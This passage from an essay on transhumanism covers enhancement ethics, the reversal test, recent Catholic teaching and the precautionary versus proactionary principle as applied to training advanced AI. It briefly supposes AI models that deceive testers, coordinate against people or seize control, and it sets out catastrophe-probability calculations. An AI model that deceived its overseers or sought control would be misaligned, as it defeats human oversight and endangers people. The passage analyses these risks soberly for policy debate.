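Bostrom's second argument compares humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee can't understand what it misses by having no music, philosophy or friendship of the human kind, and Bostrom sees no reason to think that evolution gave humans minds that can appreciate everything worth appreciating. He argues that human bodies and brains permit only a small part of the experiences that physics allows. Some of the others may be extremely valuable, so people have a reason to acquire the capacities that would let them find out.

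One difficulty is explaining how anyone can value something they cannot yet understand. Bostrom borrows an answer from the philosopher David Lewis, who held, roughly, that you value something if you would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking clearly. A posthuman pleasure could therefore already be one of your values, much as a child who hates olives may come to like them. Transhumanists can then say that they favour human beings and want to help them reach ideals that are beyond a human brain.

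However, we can infer very little about the quality of the unexplored region from its size. If most possible minds have experiences no human has had, some of those experiences must be forms of misery. Bostrom sensibly asks for careful exploration in small steps, which is about as much as the argument can support. People would need a further reason to move beyond the human range.

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, accepts moderate enhancement but rejects radical enhancement. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he argues that people value many things from a human point of view, and that a sufficiently changed person would stop caring about them. Fans admire a great marathon runner partly because they can imagine running as she does, only much more slowly. They would be less interested in a being that covered the distance in a few minutes. Someone who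 became posthuman might be delighted with the result, but Agar doesn't think that settles the matter, because the person deciding still has the human attachments they would be giving up.

The obvious reply is that everyone who grows up loses most of what mattered to them at five, and few adults want it back. Agar can answer that parents already know adult life to be good, whereas nobody knows this about posthuman life. That is a fair point about the first people to try it, but it would weaken as they reported what it was like.

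Radical change also raises the question of whether the original person would still be there to enjoy the new life. Bostrom admits that a being might differ so much from its human predecessor that it was no longer the same person, and he notes that Christians face a similar puzzle about souls purified for heaven. He thinks that adding capacities threatens identity less than removing them, provided that memories, projects and feelings survive. Someone who gains fifty years of life and a perfect memory probably remains the same person, but this is much less clear for someone whose thoughts no human could follow.

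### The right to change oneself

More has defended "morphological freedom", the freedom to alter one's own body and mind by technology. Adults may already choose tattoos, cosmetic surgery and sterilisation, even when other people disapprove. If they may do so because their bodies belong to them, they may also choose an implant that improves memory. The principle also protects people who want to stay as they are. Bostrom accepts it in most cases but allows limits where one person's choice seriously affects others. He cites the history of eugenics as a reason to keep governments from deciding what a better human being would be.

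Having a right to do something doesn't make it good, so More's argument supports legally permitting enhancement but doesn't settle whether enhancement is good. The argument also applies only to people who can consent, but many of the proposals concern children and embryos.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that people whose parents had designed their genes might be unable to see their lives as entirely of their own making. A daughter can question and reject her upbringing, but she can't do the same with her genes. Her parents would have made an irrevocable decision about her that she could never make about them, and Habermas thought this would damage the equality between free persons. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where parents can safely assume that the child would agree.

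No child chooses her own genes in any case, and defenders of enhancement ask why a genome assembled by chance should leave her freer than one her parents picked. Habermas would say that a genome assembled by chance doesn't reflect anyone's plans for her. This seems right when parents want a concert pianist and select for one. It is less persuasive when they choose a stronger immune system or a better memory, which would help her do whatever she liked, including things her parents hated. And his objection doesn't apply to a seventy-year-old who wants the body of a thirty-year-old.

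### Merging with AI

Kurzweil hopes that people will keep up with their machines by merging with them. He expects that in the 2030s tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect the outer layers of the brain to computers elsewhere, so that part of each person's thinking takes place outside the skull. Natasha Vita-More has a similar hope, which she has approached as a designer. Her 1997 concept, "Primo Posthuman", was a whole replacement body with upgradable parts. Both think that people could become superintelligent by merging with machines, as well as build superintelligent machines.

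If merging with AI multiplies a person's intelligence a billionfold, as Kurzweil's figures suggest, the original brain supplies about a billionth of the result, and it is unclear whether the person would survive. Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern, which already survives the replacement of the body's atoms, and that gradual additions would preserve it. But replacing atoms leaves the pattern much the same, while growth on this scale would make it unrecognisable. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider warned that some people who tried to merge with AI might end their own existence without realising it.

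A person who merged with an AI might still count as the same person if her original brain kept setting the goals and the artificial part carried them out, as a minister directs a large department. The artificial part would have to pursue her goals faithfully, which is the alignment problem within a single mind.

### Would a solved world be empty?

A different fear is that success would leave people with nothing to do. Bostrom took this up in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a "solved world" where technology has matured and politics has gone well. Machines have taken all the jobs, and Bostrom thinks effort outside work would have no practical point either. People often say that if they didn't have to work, they would exercise, learn languages or bring up children. In a solved world, a pill could keep them fit, a device could install the language, and a robot might be a more patient parent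 than they are.

He answers that five things could still make life good. People could feel intense pleasure. They could take that pleasure in something worth attending to, such as beauty or truth, and so be more than merely contented. They could do things for their own sake. They could adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole without carrying it there. And they would still have ties to other people and to traditions, which create tasks no machine can take over. For example, a robot can't meet someone's wish for a song written by a friend, even if the robot's song would be better.

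Many readers will find golf a poor substitute for being needed. A nurse knows that her patients would suffer without her, and no game provides that kind of purpose. Bostrom concedes that it would become scarcer. But the nurse's usefulness depends on other people's illness, and hardly anyone thinks hospitals should keep patients ill to give nurses meaningful careers. Losing this purpose seems a reason to regret part of the solved world, but not a reason to keep the problems that make people needed.

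### Dignity, disgust and gratitude

Francis Fukuyama, the political scientist who called transhumanism the world's most dangerous idea, was worried about equality. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) he argued that equal rights depend on a human essence that everyone shares, which he called "Factor X". He thought it came from the whole combination of traits such as reason, language and emotion, rather than from any one of them. He feared that people who altered that combination in themselves or their children would claim greater rights, and that those left behind would have no common nature to appeal to.

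Bostrom replied that dignity has never depended on equal ability. A Nobel laureate and a man who can't read have the same vote, and societies have extended equal standing to groups they once excluded. He sees no reason why humans and posthumans couldn't extend it to each other. But existing equality covers people whose abilities fall within a fairly narrow range. Where the gap is wider, as between adults and young children, the law protects both but lets only the adults vote. A posthuman might think this a reasonable way to treat humans. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued that moral status works as a threshold, so anyone who qualifies as a person has full status, and greater intelligence doesn't increase it. Fukuyama's fear would be groundless if posthumans agreed with Buchanan, but nobody can guarantee that they would.

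Transhumanists demand wide access, which would help to prevent such a gap, but their demand does not include a way to achieve it.

In a 1997 essay against human cloning, Kass argued that repugnance can express a wisdom that people can't fully put into words, as when they recoil from incest without being able to say exactly what is wrong with it. But people have also felt repugnance at interracial marriage, and at the first heart transplants and test-tube babies, and most of them, or their grandchildren, got over it. Since wise disgust and prejudice feel the same, someone has to look for a reason behind the feeling before giving it much weight. It may be worth looking, because a strong reaction that survives familiarity and argument is some evidence that a reason exists.

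Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued against human enhancement in *The Case against Perfection* (an essay in 2004 and a book in 2007). He thinks the drive to enhance expresses a wish for mastery that leaves no room for gratitude. Parents who order their child's qualities don't learn what he calls "openness to the unbidden", which comes from accepting a child as a gift. He also predicts a loss of solidarity, because successful people share their wealth partly out of knowing that their talents were luck. They might feel less obligation to people who could have bought the same talents but didn't.

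The philosopher Frances Kamm answered Sandel that people can want a good thing for their children without wanting mastery as such, and that nature's gifts include cancer. Sandel supports medicine because he says it restores and respects natural functions, so his case depends on a distinction between healing and enhancing. Vaccination is hard to classify this way because it gives healthy people an immunity they never had. His argument about solidarity is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on what counts as natural, but it rests on a prediction about how people would behave, which could be wrong.

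Bill McKibben, an environmental writer, thinks that people in rich countries already have enough. In *Enough* (2003), he described running a marathon and argued that genetic engineering would make such efforts meaningless, because runners could no longer tell whether the achievement was their own. He also predicted an arms race in which every child would be outdated once better enhancements became available. Some parents would doubtless compete like that, but it would be a surprising coincidence if people already had exactly enough health and intelligence.

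### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, turned that suspicion into a procedure. They began with evidence that people favour whatever they already have. In one experiment, researchers gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate at random, then let them swap. About half should have wanted to, but roughly 90 per cent kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, which would not be an error. A survey of Californian electricity customers is harder to explain that way. Some had a reliable supply and others a less reliable but cheaper one. About 60 per cent of the first group preferred the service they had, and only 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper one. In the second group, 58 per cent preferred the service they had, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

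Status quo bias, as Bostrom and Ord define it, is an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The test for it works like this, with intelligence as the example:

1. Someone judges that raising everyone's intelligence by a medically safe method would make the world worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering everyone's intelligence would make the world better.
3. If the answer is no, that person must think that the present level is better than any level a little above or below it.
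4. Few of the possible levels could have that property, so it would be a coincidence if the actual level did. The critic owes an explanation.
5. If the critic can't give one, status quo bias is a likely source of the original judgment.

Intelligence helps people do things besides compete, such as invent medicines or understand a contract, so raising everyone's intelligence would bring more of these benefits. Bostrom and Ord quote two writers who suggest otherwise. The bioethicist Søren Holm wondered what the status of Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would be if everyone could go there, and another writer concluded that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would benefit. This objection assumes that intelligence only helps people get ahead of others. If so, lowering everyone's intelligence equally should do no harm. Almost nobody would accept this, because it implies that governments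 need not protect children's brains by removing lead from water pipes, provided that every child drinks the same amount.

*Reversal Test*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, applies the same steps to lifespan. Anyone who thinks longer lives would be bad, because of boredom or crowding, should either welcome shorter ones or explain why the present length is best. The critic may have a good explanation, so the test does not prove them wrong. For instance, evolution may have produced the present length for a reason, although it was selecting for reproduction among hunter-gatherers, and people now have other aims and plenty of food. The change itself might also be disruptive, even if life afterwards would be better.

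Bostrom and Ord designed a second version of the test to account for the drawbacks of change itself. In it, a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors have a safe gene therapy that would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would use it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than before. If it seems absurd to add fresh poison to stay at the old level, then the higher level is worth having, and it is hard to see why people should wait for a poisoning before they seek it.

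Steve Clarke (2016) argues that critics can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they supposed. Another challenge comes from the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, who denied that attachment to existing things is always a bias. A man may reasonably refuse to exchange a painting he loves for a slightly better one, because he values that painting and not just the amount of beauty on his wall. People could value humanity in the same way. On this view, someone might dislike changes in both directions without believing that the present level is the best.

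The test is also less relevant to radical change than transhumanists sometimes suggest, because it compares the present level with levels nearby. Someone can agree that slightly more intelligence would be good and still think that a thousandfold increase would be bad. Agar holds this position, and it passes the test. The test also doesn't apply to Habermas's objection, which is to one person designing another, whatever the results. Bostrom and Ord restricted their argument to consequences and left open whether some enhancements might be wrong for other reasons. The test does work well against McKibben and Holm, because they claim that more would bring no benefit.

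### The Catholic Church

The Catholic Church has addressed transhumanism three times since the start of 2025, each time in more detail. Two Vatican departments, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith and the Dicastery for Culture and Education, mentioned it in an endnote to *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), their guidance on AI, which Pope Francis approved. They objected that transhumanists treat the body "more as an obstacle than as an integral part of the person's identity". In Catholic teaching, a person is an inseparable unity of body and soul, so the body shares in human dignity. They also rejected functionalism because it reduces the mind to what it does. If they are right, uploading can't preserve a person, because it leaves the body behind. In *Humans and AI* (2025), Dariusz Kowalczyk, a Jesuit at the Gregorian University in Rome, started from the same guidance and contrasted enhancement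 with the Christian view that God created human beings in his own image.

The charge of contempt for the body fits uploading better than anti-ageing medicine, which aims to keep the body a person already has. Max More has called the human body a marvellous but flawed piece of engineering. That isn't contempt, though a Catholic might object that nobody describes a friend as a piece of engineering.

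A longer treatment followed under Pope Leo XIV, who approved the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) before its publication in March. The commission, a group of theologians who advise the Vatican, found a presumption "both naive and arrogant" in the transhumanist search for immortality. It separated this from posthumanism, by which it meant a school of thought that denies that human beings are special and blurs the boundary between people and machines. (Someone can hope to become posthuman in Bostrom's sense without joining that school.)

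The commission's most distinctive argument is that dependence and vulnerability belong to every human life, and that a disability can be part of who someone is and an occasion for wisdom and beauty. People with disabilities therefore challenge a culture that discards whatever falls short. The theologians call this very delicate ground and do not claim that God directly wills congenital disabilities. A transhumanist could accept most of this argument. Doctors try to prevent blindness without implying that blind people are worth less, and a person can want a cure for herself without thinking badly of those who don't. But the commission's worry has a historical basis. Twentieth-century eugenicists also meant to improve the human race, and they sterilised people they judged unfit.

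In May, Leo XIV (2026) made the argument part of his own teaching in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal letter to the whole Church, marking 135 years since Leo XIII wrote about industrial labour in *Rerum Novarum*. The pope compares transhumanism and posthumanism to an archipelago of ideas joined by a common sea, the wish to transcend the human condition through technology. He thinks it right to relieve suffering and does not object to technology itself, but he worries about seeing the human being as something to perfect or surpass. He argues that people who accept this view will more easily regard some lives as less worthy and justify "necessary sacrifices", which the most vulnerable will bear.

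He also defends limits for their own sake. He argues that people learn compassion and discover how much they need one another through illness, failure and loss, so that humanity "flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them". In his view, abolishing suffering completely would also abolish love, since nobody who loves can avoid suffering. Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering, would reply that a nervous system could feel love without grief. Neither man can point to an example that supports his claim.

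The reversal test is useful here. If suffering deepens people, would more of it be better? Leo plainly doesn't think so, because he praises progress that relieves it. He needs to say how much relief is too much, and he comes close when he accepts new technology as long as people keep "the capacity for relationship and love". That standard would allow a painkiller but not a drug that removed all attachment. But it would also seem to allow Bostrom's example of a posthuman, a healthy five-hundred-year-old woman with a large family and many friends.

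Leo's deeper disagreement is theological. He accepts that people should want to become "more than human", and says that Christians have wanted it for centuries. But he holds, following Thomas Aquinas, that no created power can bring it about, because it is a gift from God through grace. Someone who believes this can reject the first premise of Bostrom's argument about ageing, or at least weaken it considerably, because death doesn't deprive the faithful of everything. For other readers, only the argument about limits remains, and it supports caution about the most extreme proposals much better than it supports accepting death at eighty.

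In September 2025, More complained that critics misdescribe transhumanism. The International Theological Commission then did so too, attributing to the movement a "naively uncritical view of scientific and technological progress". Bostrom wrote two decades ago that transhumanism doesn't entail optimism about technology, and he made avoiding human extinction its first requirement. More had also denied that progress is inevitable. The Commission's description fits Kurzweil better, and it would fit many of the Extropians the *Observer* met in 1995. Leo XIV is more careful, and calls transhumanism a range of views that is hard to define. Leo's objection would stand even if the movement were described more fairly, because More does think that ageing and death are defects to repair.

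## Must a new technology be shown safe before it is allowed?

People who agree with More that ageing and death are defects may still disagree about what inventors should have to show before testing a remedy. Environmental lawyers and campaigners debated a similar question long before transhumanists did. Many settled on the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require restrictions on an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. More wrote his proactionary principle to replace it.

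### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle seems to have begun in German environmental policy, and governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". For example, a government that suspects a pesticide of killing fish can restrict it without waiting for proof, but the restriction should be worth its cost.

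The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists agreed on in 1998, is stronger. It covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and has no clause about cost. Precautionary measures "should be taken", and the people who propose an activity bear the burden of proof.

In *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), Max More quotes both texts and distinguishes carefully between such rules, but still concludes that all of them are biased against progress. He also gives a version, without naming a source, that forbids developing a new technology until science has proved it will cause no harm. That rule would stop nearly every new technology, because nobody could prove that even a bicycle will cause no harm.

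Max More's 2013 chapter in *The Transhumanist Reader* lists things that a literal reading of the precautionary principle would have prohibited, including aeroplanes, aspirin, knives and penicillin, which is toxic to guinea pigs. He also argues that the principle is itself dangerous, because blocking useful technologies endangers people's health, and that by its own standard people should therefore take precautions against using it.

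These arguments work well against the Wingspread wording but poorly against the Rio Declaration's. Penicillin saved people who would otherwise have died of infections, so banning it would not have been a cost-effective way to protect anyone. More's answer is that the principle is vague, and that regulators like the vagueness because it lets them choose whom to restrict. This may be true, but the evidence would have to come from how agencies behave, not from the Declaration's wording.

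### The proactionary principle, clause by clause

More drafted the principle after a 2004 summit that the Extropy Institute held, where Kurzweil and the anti-ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey were among the keynote participants. More's first draft had seven clauses. By the time he posted a near-final text to the Extropians' list in November 2005, there were ten (More's *The Proactionary Principle* asked the list's members for comments), and the 2013 chapter groups them under five headings. The substance changed little. In short, the ten clauses are:

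1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Whoever proposes a restriction bears the burden of proof.
2. Use objective methods, including explicit forecasts, disinterested experts and a devil's advocate.
3. Be comprehensive. Consider every reasonable option, including doing nothing, and estimate what people would lose by giving the technology up.
4. Hear from everyone the decision might affect.
5. Keep the method no more complex than necessary.
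6. Set priorities. Human and other intelligent life comes before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, known threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible effects before passing ones.
7. Keep measures in proportion. Consider a restriction only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity".
8. Respect trade-offs, and let people make their own where that is feasible.
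9. Treat technological risks on the same basis as natural ones, and count the benefits of technology in full.
10. Arrange for someone to revisit the decision when conditions may have changed.

A cautious regulator could accept most of this as good administration. The parts that favour innovation are the burden of proof, the demand for significant probability, and the counting of lost opportunities. Econlib (2007) argued that the whole principle rests on the economist's concept of opportunity cost, by which progress that a restriction prevents is as much a loss as the damage an invention does, although nobody sees it. For example, when a patient dies while a useful drug is stuck in review, there is no public inquiry.

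The clause on priorities gives conflicting rankings when a threat is both hypothetical and irreversible, as extinction caused by AI would be. Putting known threats before hypothetical ones places extinction near the bottom of the list, but putting irreversible effects before passing ones places it at the top. More also tells decision-makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value "by giving priority to more certain over less certain threats", as if the two always went together. But a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million, far more than a disaster certain to kill one million, so a decision-maker who followed expected value would deal with the uncertain threat first.

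In 2013 More added that major policy changes are less justified when uncertainty is greater, which is nearly the reverse of precaution. This protects existing policy, whatever it is. If the existing policy is to let companies build any machine they like, keeping it might change the world much more than a new law would.

### Fuller's taste for risk

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, wrote *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014) with Veronika Lipinska. Fuller sees risk itself as an opportunity, whereas More wants people to accept risks when the benefits justify them. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller complained that Bostrom's worry about superintelligence was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". He thought a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity was much more likely than one that killed everybody, and he argued that severe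 disruption gives people a chance to pursue ideals that ordinary politics would frustrate.

Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation who tried to work out what would happen after a nuclear war. Fuller recommended the same exercise in another IEET essay. He argued that planners should imagine that a quarter or a half of the world's people have died, decide which technologies the survivors would need, and develop them now. If the disaster never happens, everyone still has the technologies. He counts the internet among the benefits of such planning during the Cold War.

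This is a good reason to prepare for disasters, but not to risk one. The benefits Fuller describes came from planning for a war that never happened, and a more dangerous Cold War would not have made them larger. He also thinks human beings are too weak to annihilate themselves and resourceful enough to recover from their lesser mistakes. That might be true of the weapons people have built so far, but we can infer little from it about a machine more intelligent than its makers.

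Fuller grants that people who fail to survive a great change wouldn't share the survivors' good opinion of it. In an interview for the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he also conceded that the hopes behind risk-taking may not come true in time to matter, and cited the financial crisis as a case where the same psychology ended badly.

### Training a much more capable model

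Suppose a company asks a government for permission to train an AI model much more capable than any that exists. Each rule would treat the request differently.

| | Rio | Wingspread | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | Nobody needs full proof; the government may act on a serious threat | The company must show that the activity is safe | The government must show that a restriction is justified |
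| Which costs count? | Serious or irreversible damage, and the cost of preventing it | Harm to health or the environment | Harm from the model, harm from the restriction, and benefits lost by waiting |
| What would change the verdict? | Evidence that the threat is small or the restriction too expensive | Evidence of safety | Evidence that severe harm is significantly probable |

In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) apply the stronger kind of precaution to AI and want companies to establish that their products are safe before releasing them. Testers would then have a finished model to examine. Proving anything about an untrained model is much harder, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A company probably couldn't prove beforehand that the training was safe, but under More's rule the government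 would find it just as hard to prove that it was dangerous. When evidence is this scarce, whoever bears the burden of proof will lose, so the choice of rule nearly decides whether the training goes ahead.

Evidence from earlier models would help. If the company's last model had deceived its testers, the government could argue that a more capable one would be harder to catch. More's principle would then allow a restriction, provided it was the narrowest that would work. If several models in a row had behaved well under severe testing, supporters of precaution should become more willing to approve the next one. The company could also train the model in stages and test it between them. More writes that limited experiments may be better than universal prohibition, and a cautious regulator could agree to them too. More and the regulator would still disagree about what to do when a test was inconclusive.

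Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, point out that how much knowledge people want before acting probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Companies that benefit from higher production don't bear the full burden of the pollution, while people worried about their water would rather wait. Similarly, an AI company earns the revenue from a new model while everyone shares the risk of a disaster. This complicates More's clause about letting people make their own trade-offs, because a patient can refuse a risky drug but can't opt out of the risk that somebody else's AI will kill everyone.

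### Liability instead of a regulator

More applied his principle to AI in the 2023 essay "Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity". He stressed how much people stood to gain from advanced AI, listed obstacles a machine would have to overcome to destroy humanity, and recommended managing the dangers through existing institutions. He wanted courts to hold the creators and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, and property and contract law, and insurers to help compensate victims. He opposed a central department of AI, which he expected to treat every innovation as dangerous until proven safe.

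In theory, liability lets companies experiment but gives them a reason to be careful, because they pay for the damage they do. Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar who defends negligence law with reservations, thinks the common law of torts (which compensates people for injuries) will largely govern frontier AI for now, because the rules that apply before release are weak.

But existing law may not examine the most important decision, which is whether to train a model at all. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that a victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and that courts usually interpret this narrowly. If a woman hits a pedestrian with her SUV, the court asks whether she was speeding or texting, not whether she needed such a large car or whether her journey was worth the risk to other people. In an AI case, a court might likewise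 ask only whether the company had tested its model properly. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, sees more promise in products liability, which focuses on defects in the product itself.

Liability is also a weak deterrent to very large harms. *Principles for product liability with application to AI*, a post on LessWrong, notes that a single extreme event could bankrupt the company responsible. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion and it has a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, but no insurer could pay $10 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

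More's case against a regulator depends on the incentives of officials, for which he cites the economist Gordon Tullock. He calls America's Nuclear Regulatory Commission a classic example of harmful regulation. The public will blame such an agency for an accident at a reactor it approved, but hardly anyone blames it for rejecting one, even if people breathe coal smoke as a result. So the agency has a reason to be too strict. More also fears regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. A captured AI agency might be lenient with the largest companies and severe with their smaller rivals.

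### Wood's objections and More's reply

David Wood, a British futurist who shares many of More's hopes, answered the essay in June 2023 in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He objected that More offered only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry towards its benefits. In his analogy, travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river can look for a better place to cross, or build a bridge. Wood also thought More was wrong to multiply probabilities, and argued that regulation needn't forbid all trial and error, because regulators can distinguish "harm" from "ruin". In his view, governments should let people make and learn from local mistakes, but should be much stricter where a mistake could have global and ruinous consequences.

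More replied in a comment three days later. He denied wanting the benefits as fast as possible, and pointed out that several measures in his essay would slow AI down compared with doing nothing. He said that if he thought as Wood described, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability, and he had done the opposite. This answers the first objection well. He found Wood's suggestions on regulation compatible with his own, but said that real agencies repeatedly fail to behave as their advocates hope, and that the point needed a longer discussion. He didn't explain what should replace an agency where the danger is ruin.

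He gave most ground on the arithmetic. His essay had borrowed a list of conditions from the writer Rohit Krishnan, whose *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it* imitates the Drake equation, an astronomer's formula for the number of civilisations in the galaxy that people could detect. More's version of the list has eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI must be really intelligent, have goals of its own, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, have no rivals of its kind, have an alien morality, improve itself, and deceive people. Suppose that each condition has a 50 per cent chance of holding, that they are independent, and that a catastrophe needs all of them. Then the chance of catastrophe is

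0.5⁸ ≈ 0.004, or about 0.4 per cent.

Wood replied that AI could lead to catastrophe in many ways. Someone might hack it or configure it badly, it might have a design flaw, or it might meet conditions that its makers didn't anticipate. Suppose there are four independent paths to disaster, each with a 10 per cent chance, and any one is enough. The chance of avoiding all four is 0.9⁴, so the chance of disaster is

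1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34, or about 34 per cent.

(Adding the four chances gives 40 per cent, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once.)

The 50 and 10 per cent figures are only illustrations, and the assumption of independence is doubtful in both calculations. An AI that can improve itself and deceive people is also more likely to be uncontrollable. If the first condition has a 50 per cent chance, and each later one has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all eight hold rises from 0.4 to about 10 per cent. If the eight conditions always occurred together, it would be 50 per cent.

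Correlation has the opposite effect on Wood's sum. His paths may share a cause, such as careless developers. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that developers are careless. If they are, each of the four paths has an independent 50 per cent chance of leading to disaster, while careful developers avoid all four. Each path still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one disaster falls from 34 to about 19 per cent because the disasters tend to happen together. If they always happened together, it would fall to 10 per cent. With enough correlation, More's method can give a higher figure than Wood's.

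Both results also depend on what goes into the list. Krishnan mentions an argument, which he regards as speculative, that several AIs might coordinate against people. If that is right, a catastrophe doesn't require a unique AI, and dropping that condition doubles the first result. Wood writes that catastrophe would come from two or more adverse developments in combination. If it took at least two of the four events in the example, the chance would be only about 5 per cent. Later, in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025), he adds the danger that a few people will control systems close to AGI. This raises the total only to the extent that the other paths don't already include it.

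More admitted that multiplying probabilities had made him uneasy. He still thought it mostly suitable for the specific story in which AI dooms humanity, but agreed that adding made sense for the full range of AI risks. This division is sensible but less reassuring than it sounds. If the doom story has a 0.4 per cent chance and three other independent paths have 10 per cent each, the chance of some disaster is about 27 per cent, although some of those disasters might fall far short of extinction.

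### Can people learn from an error that kills them?

Max More values experiments because nobody can foresee all the effects of a technology, and people have to discover the rest by using it. He calls this "learning by acting". The objection is that people can't learn from an error that kills everyone.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* helps show how much the objection covers by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and whether the victims can endure them. A car theft affects one owner, who can endure it. A fatal crash kills the driver, but other drivers can learn from it. The thinning of the ozone layer affected the whole world, but people survived to notice it and phase out the chemicals responsible. Only a risk that is both global and terminal leaves nobody to learn from it. More's long list of technologies that turned out well can't show that trial and error is safe in such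 a case, because everyone able to consult the record belongs to a civilisation that survived.

In 2013 More named superintelligent AI, runaway nanomachines and engineered viruses as possible causes of extinction, and he thought people should discuss them without becoming obsessed. His clause about proportion also allows a government to restrict AI if it has evidence of a significant danger, but he never specified how probable such a danger has to be. People tolerate a 1 per cent chance that a kettle will break, but a 1 per cent chance of a crash would keep an aeroplane on the ground. If the required probability falls as the possible harm grows, which seems reasonable, even a small chance of extinction would be significant, and the proactionary principle would permit a good deal of precaution. The government would still have the burden of proof, though, and it would have no earlier extinctions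 from which to estimate the odds.

More's other main answer is that "stopping progress to eliminate risk is itself risky". If some group is trying to make a superbug, everyone else needs faster ways to identify and defeat it, and advanced AI might supply them. But as a commenter on the LessWrong post *Bostrom Goes Unheard* points out, almost every other threat to humanity's survival has remedies that don't endanger humanity themselves, so only the extra help from AI should count in its favour. If ordinary research could remove 60 per cent of the danger from pandemics, and research with advanced AI could remove 80 per cent, the benefit from AI would be 20 percentage points. More's argument is strongest where the threat is another developer's AI, because stopping one such system may require another. Its strength in that case depends on whether governments could restrain all the developers at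 once, as advocates of a pause hope.

The failure of regulators is also a weaker objection when the danger is extinction. For ordinary AI products, a bad agency may well be worse than the courts. But courts can't compensate anyone after extinction, so More would need to show that a bad agency is worse than no check at all. It might be, because an agency could wrongly certify a dangerous model as safe and make everyone less careful. But this is a harder case to make than the one against a slow and expensive licensing office.

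A defender of More could probably best reply that errors will be small at first. If weak models fail in the same ways as strong ones, developers can correct the faults while they do little damage. This requires gradual progress, which More, who expects a surge slowed by many constraints, can assume more easily than someone who expects Good's intelligence explosion. Developers also need time to learn from each failure. If models are improving at about twice their earlier rate, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, developers have half as long to learn before a system well beyond their experience arrives. Some faults, such as a willingness to seize control, might also not show in a system too weak to act on them.

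### Rubin's beneficial precaution

In *Beneficial Precaution*, Edward Rubin, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, looks for policies on the singularity that a government could adopt without deciding which experts to believe. Some specialists think the singularity is imminent and others dismiss it as science fiction, and policy-makers can't follow the technical arguments well enough to judge between them. Rubin recommends energetic measures that would soften the crisis if it came and would bring immediate benefits, or at worst minor drawbacks, if it didn't.

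His precedent is climate change, which he says technical specialists disagreed about for some three decades. Governments could have spent that time building renewable power, public transport and more intelligent buildings, all of which would have been useful even if the sceptics had been right. He fears that the singularity will bring mass unemployment, followed by the end of democracy, rather than extinction. So he proposes retraining unemployed people for service jobs, spending more on the arts, and having schools prepare children for leisure as well as work.

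This approach makes the burden of proof much less important, because the measures are worth having anyway. Someone who preferred the Wingspread Statement would have no reason to object to them, and More could support them if they passed his cost-benefit test. The proposals vary in quality. Retraining people for service jobs will prepare them poorly if machines take those jobs too, but an education that helps people use their free time well would still be valuable.

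The same method could apply to more violent dangers. Secure computer networks and rapid vaccine production protect people against human criminals and natural diseases, and would also make some attacks by a hostile AI less likely to succeed. But a government that took these measures would still have to decide whether to let the company train its model. The method doesn't help with that decision, because it relies on measures with little downside whoever turns out to be right, and either allowing or forbidding the training could have very bad consequences.

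## How much risk would the benefits of superintelligence justify?

Deciding whether to build superintelligence requires comparing the danger of building it with the danger of going without it, whoever bears the burden of proof. Nick Bostrom made this comparison in 2003 and again in 2026, and reached very different results because he counted different people. On an impersonal view, people who might come to exist count as well as those who already do, while on a person-affecting view only existing people count.

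### Everyone who might ever live

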